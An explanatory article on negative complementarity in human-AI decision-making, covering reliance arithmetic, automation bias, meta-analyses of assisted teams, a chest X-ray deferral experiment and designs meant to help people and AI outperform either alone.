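# When AI assistance makes the combined human and machine team worse

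## What it means for AI help to make a team worse

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on many kinds of decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a review is fake, and how much stock a shop should order. People with AI help often decide less accurately than the AI would alone, and sometimes less accurately than they would without its help. The general name for both losses is negative complementarity. Most people expect what researchers call complementarity, or synergy, in which a person with AI advice decides better than either the person or the AI would alone.

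An experiment on hotel reviews shows a loss against the better partner, meaning that the team does worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever does better, without a loss against the person alone. In Cabrera et al. (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, online workers judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were written by real guests or made up. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports that people alone got 55% right, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the assisted team still scored 4 points below the AI.

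The "AI" was a script with a fixed error rate, and it made most of its errors on two kinds of reviews. It got 19 of 20 ordinary reviews right, but only 2 of 5 very short ones and 1 of 5 with many exclamation marks. The experimenters told participants that it was 90% accurate. One group saw only its answers, while another also saw a note whenever a review was one of the two weak kinds. Only the group with the notes clearly beat the people without AI, by between 6 and 22 points. The middle of that range is 14, so the 69% appears to be the score of the group with the notes, and even that group did worse than the AI.

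By contrast, in a task on bird photographs that used the same script and the same kind of notes, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. The team did better than either alone, which is called complementarity. These figures are rough because each group had about 25 people, but the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its accuracy alone does not determine whether the team does better.

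Which loss matters depends on the alternatives. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety sometimes rules out full automation, and then it makes sense to compare the team with the person alone. Where the AI could do the job unaided, a team that scores below it loses accuracy by involving people. That loss may still be worth accepting if the people catch rare but very serious errors. Both comparisons are relative. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that an unskilled person and a poor AI can achieve complementarity just by performing less badly together than either does alone.

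### The four-cell table

Suppose that a person and an AI answer the same cases separately. Every case then falls into one of four cells, here with invented percentages:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | Both right: 60% | Only the person right (Ω): 10% |
| Person wrong | Only the AI right (R): 20% | Both wrong: 10% |

The person alone scores H = 60 + 10 = 70%, and the AI alone scores A = 60 + 20 = 80%. The symbols Ω and R come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls Ω the opportunity, because a human answer would correct the AI in those cases, and R the risk, because a human answer would replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one.

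Now let the person see the AI's answer before deciding. Assume that nothing changes where the two were both right or both wrong. All the movement then happens in the other two cells. Let h be the fraction of the Ω cases in which the person drops a right answer, and let r be the fraction of the R cases in which the person takes up the AI's right answer. The accuracy of the team is

T = H − hΩ + rR.

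If h = 0.6 and r = 0.4, the person loses 6 points and gains 8, so the team scores 72%, which is above the person and below the AI. If h = 0.9 and r = 0.3, the person loses 9 points and gains 6, so the team scores 67%, which is below both. Someone who always chose whichever partner was right would score 90%, missing only the cases that both get wrong. Shi and colleagues call this ideal chooser an oracle, and its gain over the better partner equals the smaller of Ω and R, which is 10 points here.

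The team does worse than the person alone when hΩ is larger than rR. In the example R is twice Ω, so the person would have to drop right answers more than twice as readily as he or she adopts them. The team falls below the AI much more easily. This happens when the points lost by refusing the AI's right answers, (1 − r)R, exceed those gained by overruling its wrong ones, (1 − h)Ω. In the example, someone who refuses the AI's answer in a quarter of the R cases loses 5 points, and has to overrule the AI in half of the Ω cases to get back to 80%.

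The formula also gives a minimum condition for complementarity: the person has to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong, so that r exceeds h. Suppose a person cannot tell good advice from bad and switches to the AI's answer in the same fraction p of disagreements, whichever of them is right. Then h and r both equal p, and the formula reduces to T = (1 − p)H + pA. This is a weighted average of the two partners' scores, so it cannot exceed the higher one. Blind switching in about 78% of disagreements would be enough to raise the hotel score from 55% to 69%, but no rate of blind switching would produce the 90% on the birds.

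Team accuracy alone does not show which of these things is happening. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, explains that the same gain can come from taking correct advice more often or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart more reliably. In the worked example, a team with h = 0.6 and r = 0.4 scores 72%, and so does a team with h = 0.2 and r = 0.2. The person in the first team follows the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right, while the person in the second mostly ignores it. Improving these two teams would require quite different changes, so anyone trying to do so needs to know h and r separately.

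In real data, the sizes of the cells vary a good deal. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared majority votes of online participants with the language model GPT-5-mini on questions of knowledge, fact-checking, long reading passages and deception. Both were right on 41.0% of the questions, only the people on 8.9%, only the AI on 27.9%, and neither on 22.2%. The people therefore scored 49.9% and the AI 68.9%, and the oracle would have scored 77.8%. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that resemble the oversight of AI systems, such as spotting unsafe plans, and found the partners more evenly matched. Groups of three people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%, so the oracle would have scored 78.0%.

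Put these numbers into the formula and the two settings carry different dangers. With the cells of Xu and colleagues, people who adopt at least a third of the AI's right answers cannot end up below their own unaided score, even if they accept every one of its errors. They will very probably end up below the AI. With the nearly balanced cells of Shi and colleagues, there is more for a good team to gain, but people only have to be slightly more receptive to wrong advice than to right advice for the help to leave them worse off than before. (This treats a group's vote as if it were one person's answer, so it is a guide to the arithmetic more than a forecast.)

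All of this assumes that when the partners agree, the team keeps their shared answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lists the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong person, a right or wrong AI and a right or wrong final decision. The assumption rules out two of these, in which the team abandons an answer both partners had right or finds the right answer after both had it wrong. The assumption is reasonable for yes-or-no decisions with a single piece of advice, because two partners who are both wrong have given the same answer, so nothing prompts the person to reconsider.

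The assumption can fail in a conversation. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two language models. The people got 55.5% right alone. The stronger model, GPT-4o, got 71% right by itself, and people working with it did better than that. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which the formula does not allow for. The same analysis gave the opposite result on an older data set, in which people saw a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. So the formula is a good model of advice but a poorer model of dialogue, where a wrong answer from the AI may still help the person reach a right one.

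### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

The two fractions in the formula correspond to two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and h is its rate among the cases the person would have got right. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right, and 1 − r is its rate among the cases only the AI got right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with a computer, traces this distinction to the automation researchers Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished the misuse of unreliable automation from the disuse of reliable automation. One person can easily make both mistakes, accepting bad advice on one case and rejecting good advice on the next.

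Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, in which people give the machine's output more weight than it deserves relative to their own information. The term comes from airline research in the 1990s. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied pilots in highly automated cockpits and used the term for errors that arise when automated cues replace an active search for information. These can be omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

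A higher average can hide new errors that people would rarely make by themselves. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid did not announce six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of these, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with an average of 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

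Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a trial of experienced pilots, nearly all of whom shut down an engine after a false warning from the cockpit's alerting system. The same pilots wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### What the pooled experiments show

The fullest evidence on how common the two losses are comes from meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments. For the 2024 meta-analysis that includes the hotel reviews, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only experiments that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the assisted team. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is one comparison on one measure of performance.

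The experiments measured performance in different units, so the meta-analysis converts every result into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

g = J × (mean of the team − mean of the comparison) / pooled standard deviation.

The factor J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For two groups of 25 people it is about 0.98. If individual scores in an experiment have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored about 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

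| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better partner, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better partner, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Against the better partner, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
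| Against the better partner, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, then, people did better with AI help than alone, but the team did worse than the better partner would have done alone. In some individual experiments the team also did worse than the person alone, but these are exceptions in this literature. The +0.64 may be somewhat too high, because tests for publication bias suggest that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. The same tests found no sign of this bias in the comparison with the better partner.

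The largest difference in the table is between cases where the person was the stronger partner and cases where the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, based on the four cells. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who is better than the AI starts from the higher score and needs only a few good corrections to improve on it, while a weaker person has to defer repeatedly just to reach the AI's level, and each right answer they reject counts as a loss.

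Decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, supplied about 85% of the effect sizes. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press statement on the research, lists deepfake detection, demand forecasting and medical diagnosis as examples. Creation tasks, such as writing a summary or producing an image, supplied only 34 effect sizes. Their average gain could be zero, since the confidence interval runs from below zero to well above it, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. The proposed reason for the difference is that creative work mixes parts people do well with routine parts an AI can fill in, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and one had to defer to the other.

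Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or the AI's confidence in it, did not significantly change how the team compared with the better partner or with the person alone. Designers had put much effort into these features, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to spend less time on them. This average across very different experiments does not rule out that some explanations help. The results varied enormously, and about 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better partner came from something other than sampling error.

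The studies end in June 2023, before most experimental work with language models. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that many of the systems were simple classifiers, so the averages may not apply to work with current AI. There was a hint of improvement within the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

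*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later meta-analysis by the same researchers, covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It uses a pipeline of AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. The run of October 26, 2026 covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes) but worse than the better partner (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The old and new intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that the problem has grown, but it persists with the newer tools.

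This second result rests on only 171 of the review's 1,955 effect sizes, because only those come with a measurement of the AI alone. The other experiments could not have detected even a large loss against the better partner. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it lags behind the newest models. The AI agents could have introduced errors, although a check by a model from another company found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the papers it sampled.

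Some of the secondary findings differ from those of 2024. Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task came closer to synergy than the rest. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as ideas to test in new experiments, because studies that use explanations or divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

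Researchers and designers draw four different conclusions from results like these. Some would assign each case to either the person or the AI instead of combining their judgements, and a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is important evidence for this position. Others, including Campagner and colleagues, think the problem is how the two work together and that designing the collaboration better can fix it. A third group expects the losses to fade as the tools improve and people learn to use them. A fourth would have the assistant withhold, delay or reduce its advice when it would probably lower the person's accuracy.

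## The view that each case should go to a person or an AI, not both

If people combine AI advice badly with what they already know, one remedy is to stop asking them to combine it. On this view, the AI alone decides the cases it handles well, a person alone decides the others, and few cases go to a person who has seen the AI's answer. A rule that sends each case to one or the other is called deferral.

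People would still be needed under this view. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, within five years. The number of radiologists is still growing, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. Most AI products in radiology assist a radiologist who makes the decision, which is the arrangement this view opposes. The best evidence against that arrangement comes from an experiment with radiologists that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

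### The experiment on chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The experimenters showed them each X-ray in one of four conditions: alone, with an AI's predictions, with the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

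The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding from the image alone, so a radiologist with the clinical history had information the AI lacked.

Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so the experimenters compared each one with himself or herself, in three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
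- 33 radiologists read 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. These gaps were a wash-out period, meant to let them forget the earlier readings.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

The first design rules out any effect of memory, while the other two show how the same radiologist's reading of the same patient changes when the AI's prediction appears. The wash-out seems to have worked, because radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

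Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the diagnostic standard was the judgment of five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York. They read every case with its clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with this standard.

By that measure the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than one without it. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own readings scored 0.88, so the two together held more information than the AI alone.

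The radiologists did not achieve this gain. With only the X-ray, their probabilities were on average 0.226 away from the standard, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. Clinical history reduced this distance by 0.009, or about 4%. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so the true effect could plausibly range from a 2% improvement to a 5% deterioration. The radiologists did use the predictions, which moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. On average, the AI's help did not make radiologists clearly less accurate than they were alone, but most would have done better by copying the AI.

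Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's help made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also improved readings about which the radiologists had been unsure, and worsened those in which they had been confident that nothing was there. The comparison based on the radiologists' confidence is less reliable than the one based on the AI's, because a second reading tends to be less extreme than a very confident first one, so some of the change might have appeared without any AI.

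### How double counting makes good advice harmful

Extra information should never make an ideal reasoner worse off on average, so Agarwal and colleagues try to explain the losses by studying how radiologists update their beliefs.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, which means odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees signs on the X-ray that are four times as likely in patients with the condition as in patients without it. This likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI's prediction, taken alone, also has a likelihood ratio of 4. But the AI examined the same image and partly picked up the same signs, so its prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.5, to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

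Now suppose the radiologist regards the AI as an independent second opinion and multiplies the odds by the full 4. The odds become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. If doctors treat the condition at probabilities above 50%, the radiologist would correctly decide not to treat when working alone, but decides to treat with the AI's help because some of the evidence has been counted twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect.

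They distinguish it from automation neglect, which means giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own. Both mistakes fit into one equation:

log(final odds) = d × log(odds from own reading) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction).

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio (1.5 in the example) adjusted for the overlap. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d. Signal dependence neglect means using the AI's stand-alone ratio, 4, instead of 1.5.

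As long as people weigh their own reading correctly (d = 1), automation neglect alone can waste good advice but cannot make it harmful. A radiologist who uses the right ratio but gives it half weight moves from an unaided estimate of 31% to 35%, when the correct estimate is 40%. The estimate always moves toward the correct one but stops short of it. If it crosses the threshold for treatment, the correct estimate has crossed it too, so a perfect reasoner would have made the same change in the decision.

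The two mistakes can partly offset each other. The equation that best fits the experiment gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and the radiologist's own reading a weight of 0.88. In the example, the AI's low weight shrinks the double-counted factor of 4 to about 1.4, close to the correct 1.5. But a low weight cannot help when the AI's prediction, taken alone, moves the estimate in the wrong direction. The two findings were present in about 15% of cases, so an AI prediction of 30% looks like evidence of disease. For a radiologist who already strongly suspects disease, though, a prediction of 30% from the same image may be a reason to become less sure. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence becomes more sure instead, and any positive weight on it makes the estimate worse.

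The data fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, its help led radiologists to raise their probabilities on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted all the readings by how the AI's stand-alone evidence compared with what it actually added. In 22.5% of readings the two pointed in opposite directions, and the AI's help moved radiologists 0.042 further from the standard. In 25.1% they pointed the same way and the stand-alone evidence was no stronger than what the AI added, and the help moved radiologists 0.095 closer. In the remaining 52.4% the stand-alone evidence was too strong, and the help moved them 0.032 further away. Weighted by their shares, these effects nearly cancel out, which matches the overall result.

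The evidence for double counting is firmer than for automation neglect. Radiologists gave an average probability of 23% to findings that were present in only about 15% of cases. Adjusting their unaided probabilities to match how often the findings were present changes the weights to 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on their own reading, which leaves hardly any automation neglect. The equation with double counting still fits better than its rivals, although much less closely than before the adjustment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on the same mistake, which it calls correlation neglect. In its model, whether the AI's advice improves or impairs decisions depends on the AI's ability and on how much its information overlaps with the person's.

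### Dividing the cases

The argument for giving each case to either a radiologist or the AI comes from comparing radiologists alone, the AI alone, and radiologists assisted by the AI at each level of the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists did better with its help, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without seeing its prediction. Assisted radiologists were seldom the best choice, and they took about 4% longer than radiologists working alone.

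Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a rule for airspace opacity. For each AI prediction, the rule chooses the arrangement with the lowest total cost, counting diagnostic errors and about $10 of a radiologist's time per patient. If missing a real case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases and decide most of those without the AI. The most accurate division makes fewer costly errors than having radiologists read every case unaided, and it saves $4.90 of their time per case.

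These figures come from a calculation, since no radiologist in the experiment worked under such a division. People who know they receive only the cases that were hard for an AI may read them differently. The calculation also considers one finding at a time. If an AI rules out airspace opacity but a radiologist still has to examine the same X-ray for a fracture, the radiologist saves little time.

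### What a fixed rule cannot guarantee

Double counting is a human mistake, but avoiding it by having a formula combine the two opinions is harder than it looks. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, even when both parties are calibrated. A party is calibrated if, for example, exactly 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be positive.

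The theorem concerns fixed rules that turn the two parties' probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or going with the more confident party. The only rules that never do worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like, are those that always follow the same party except where the other is completely certain. Any other way of combining the two probabilities will do worse than both parties in some possible situation.

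A small example, built with the method of the proof, shows how this can happen. There are 152 cases:

| Cases | Person's probability | AI's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 80% | 30% | No |
| 14 | 30% | 80% | No |
| 56 | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| 56 | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| 6 | 100% | 30% | Yes |
| 6 | 30% | 100% | Yes |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the person gives 70 cases an 80% probability, and 56 of them are positive. Each party alone gets 132 cases right if it answers yes whenever its probability is above 50%. Averaging the two probabilities always gives a yes, because even 80% and 30% average to 55%, and yes is right in only 124 cases. Following the more confident party gives the same result. Calibration only measures how reliable an 80% is across all the cases that receive it, and here the 80% is always wrong when the other party gives 30%.

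Certainty is the exception because no further information can overturn a calibrated 100%, which is not true of 95%. If the person decides every case except those where the AI is certain, the score in the example rises to 138. Peng and colleagues suggest dividing the work this way, with one party in charge and the other stepping in only to correct obvious errors. They compare it to tennis, where an automatic system can make the line calls it is certain about.

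The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that averaging usually fails. It covers only yes-or-no answers scored as right or wrong. If the parties are scored on the squared error of their probabilities, averaging never does worse than the less accurate party. There are two ways to avoid the result. The first requires the parties' errors to be independent, which is why the majority of many jurors is more reliable than a single juror, but a person and an AI looking at the same X-ray do not meet this condition. The second is to learn from records what each combination of answers indicates. Anyone with such records for the example would see that a split of 80% and 30% always means no, and would get all 152 cases right.

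This result supports separate roles less than it may seem to, because the theorem also applies to "let the AI decide when it is confident and the person when it is not", which is itself a fixed rule for combining two opinions. The division of X-rays is defensible because Agarwal and colleagues measured how radiologists and the AI performed on the same cases. A hospital that copied the rule without such data on its own staff and patients would have no guarantee. Algorithms that learn when to defer also need joint data, which is why they train on both parties' answers.

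### A second test, on fact-checking

Two of the radiology researchers later tested a division of cases directly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 online participants to judge 30 statements each as true or false. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia, and participants saw a calibrated probability from the language model GPT-4o. They could also search the web, which the AI could not. From the results, the researchers estimated how accurate each arrangement would be:

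| Who decides | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing it | 74.8% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decides alone whenever it puts the probability that a statement is true below 33% or above 69%. A second experiment tested all the arrangements that involve people on new participants, and each came within 1.6 percentage points of its estimate. The top two were statistically indistinguishable, so once the AI has decided the clear cases, it hardly matters whether people see its opinion on the others.

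If people have to make every decision, hiding the AI's probability from them lowers performance by about 6 points, whereas in radiology it caused no loss on average. The argument for keeping people and AI apart is therefore much stronger where the AI may decide some cases alone. When people must decide every case, AI help can still be far better than none.

The participants again used the AI too little, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. They gave the AI itself about the right weight.

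### Objections

CheXpert dates from 2019, and much better systems now exist, but it is not obvious that a better AI would make the assisted team the best choice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recalculated the fact-checking results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best division of statements between people and the AI still left people a substantial, though much smaller, share, but it was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This assumes that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. Better AI might also be able to use the information that now makes radiologists useful, such as the clinical history. The argument against assistance is weaker for systems that can discuss a case. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI, and in Riedl and Weidmann's experiment, dialogue produced gains that fixed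 advice did not.

The diagnostic standard is open to challenge because it rests on the opinion of five specialists. Measured against the consensus of the participating radiologists instead, the AI falls from the 78th percentile to between the 43rd and the 48th, making it an average reader. That would weaken the case for letting it decide alone, but the AI's help also made readings significantly worse by this standard. However, the consensus comes from readings made without the AI, so it favours unaided radiologists. Measured against the specialists' average probability, without rounding it to yes or no, the AI's help brought a small improvement of about 3%. The finding that help gives little or no benefit on average is more robust than the AI's exact rank.

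Letting an AI decide cases alone also raises legal questions and questions of responsibility that error counts don't capture. If the AI clears an X-ray and misses a tumour, no doctor has looked at the image, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the mistake. Some clinicians reject the separation of roles. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), an article in a radiology journal, argues that medicine needs AI teammates, not AI doctors. One of its examples is a Google system that outperformed primary care physicians in diagnostic conversations but still cannot practise medicine. Yet the article also describes ChestLink, an autonomous system certified in Europe that detects 99.9% of abnormalities in chest X-ray screening. An AI that decides only cases it can classify with near certainty comes close to the exception in the theorem. ChestLink still misses about one abnormality in a thousand, and someone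 has to be responsible for those errors.

The remaining objection is that the radiologists had too little practice with the AI. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before, though, and all of them studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions and had to pass a test on the instructions. Those in the four-session design read 120 cases with the AI's help over at least six weeks, and the effect of the help did not steadily improve. That is still little practice compared with years of daily use, and Agarwal and colleagues leave longer training and feedback to future research. They recommend separation only while radiologists keep making these mistakes. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly and a missed case cost $10,000, the same calculation would leave only 21% of cases to the AI alone and give the other 79% to radiologists who could see its predictions.

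## The view that the way people and AI work together can be repaired

Giving each case to one partner wastes whatever the other knows about it. In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists and the AI together had more information than the AI alone, but the radiologists did not manage to use it. Many researchers blame the design of the collaboration. In a typical system, the AI's answer just appears on the screen, and the person has to work out what to do with it. These researchers argue that teams could outperform both partners if designers changed what people see, when they see it, or which cases the AI is good at. Campagner and colleagues hold a strong form of this view. They think complementarity depends mainly on how a team settles its disagreements, and much less on how accurate each partner is alone.

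### Where a gain can come from

In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) identify two reasons why a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone. One may have information that the other lacks, as when a doctor has talked to the patient. They may also have the same information but differ in ability, so that they make mistakes on different cases. The researchers tested each reason with online participants, who gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one.

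In the test of information, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI used the address, the size and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants saw only these facts, while others also saw a photograph of the house. The average errors were:

| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Assisted team | $160,095 | $148,009 |

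Only the team with the photograph clearly beat the AI. The photograph also helped people use their own knowledge when their estimate was closer than the AI's. In those cases, the final estimates captured 45% of the possible improvement with the photograph and 34% without it. But the experimenters created this advantage by withholding the photograph from the AI. Many current models could process it too, so gains of this kind last only while people have information that the AI can't get.

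In the test of ability, 144 people sorted 15 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog or airplane. Each participant worked with one of two AIs, both of which got 4 of the 15 wrong. The experimenters had trained one in the ordinary way and the other, the complementary AI, partly on people's answers, so that it would correctly classify the images people find hard. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Teams with the ordinary AI were wrong 24.7% of the time, and teams with the complementary AI 14.6%.

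The four-cell table helps to explain the difference. With the ordinary AI, only the person was right in 6.4% of cases, and both were wrong in 20.3%. With the complementary AI, the figures were 24.8% and 1.9%. Its mistakes were also easier to catch, since they tended to be on images that people found easy. When it was wrong and the person was right, people kept their answer 89% of the time, compared with 58% for the ordinary AI. The drawback was some under-reliance. Going by the reported averages, people accepted the complementary AI's right answers in roughly 64% of the cases where they needed them, compared with 82% for the ordinary AI.

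The complementary AI had an error rate of 34% on the full set of test images, against 27% for the other AI. The experimenters picked 15 images on which the two AIs were equally accurate. An organisation that chooses an AI by its stand-alone accuracy may therefore choose the one that works less well with people, although the experiment does not show which human-AI team would perform better on the full set.

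### The conditions for beating both partners

Campagner and colleagues describe each decision with three digits, for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. A 1 means right and a 0 means wrong. This gives eight reliance patterns:

| Before the final decision | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 111 | 110 |
| Only the person right | 101 | 100 (over-reliance) |
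| Only the AI right | 011 | 010 (under-reliance) |
| Both wrong | 001 | 000 |

Human correction means that the person is usually right when the final decision matches the person's answer rather than the AI's (P(101) > P(010)). Algorithmic correction means that the AI is usually right when the final decision matches its answer rather than the person's (P(011) > P(100)). If the team always keeps an answer that the person and the AI agree on, it achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold.

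In the symbols used earlier, the team beats the AI alone when (1 − h)Ω > (1 − r)R, which is the condition called human correction. It beats the person alone when rR > hΩ, which is algorithmic correction. When the AI is the stronger partner, human correction is enough for the team to beat both, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

Teams sometimes abandon shared answers, so the general condition has a correction term:

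P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001), and
P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001).

The right-hand side is the net loss from overruling answers on which the partners agreed. In a study of 288 decisions on spinal X-rays, the counts were 45 − 9 = 36 for human correction, 38 − 5 = 33 for algorithmic correction, and 16 − 10 = 6 for the net loss. The team therefore got 30 more decisions right than the AI alone and 27 more than the orthopaedists alone.

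These conditions follow from counting alone, but a designer also needs to know how to meet them. To find out, Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered before seeing the AI's advice. The last two columns below, derived from their counts, give r, the share of the AI's right answers that clinicians adopted when they themselves were wrong, and 1 − h, the share of their own right answers that they kept when the AI was wrong.

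| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Team | AI's right answers taken up | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
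| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |

The top three teams achieved complementarity. In the other four studies the AI was the stronger partner, and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a dominance trap. A much stronger AI can discourage people from looking for its mistakes, so they never make the corrections that would let the team outperform it. They recommend designs that keep people using their own judgement even when the AI is very good.

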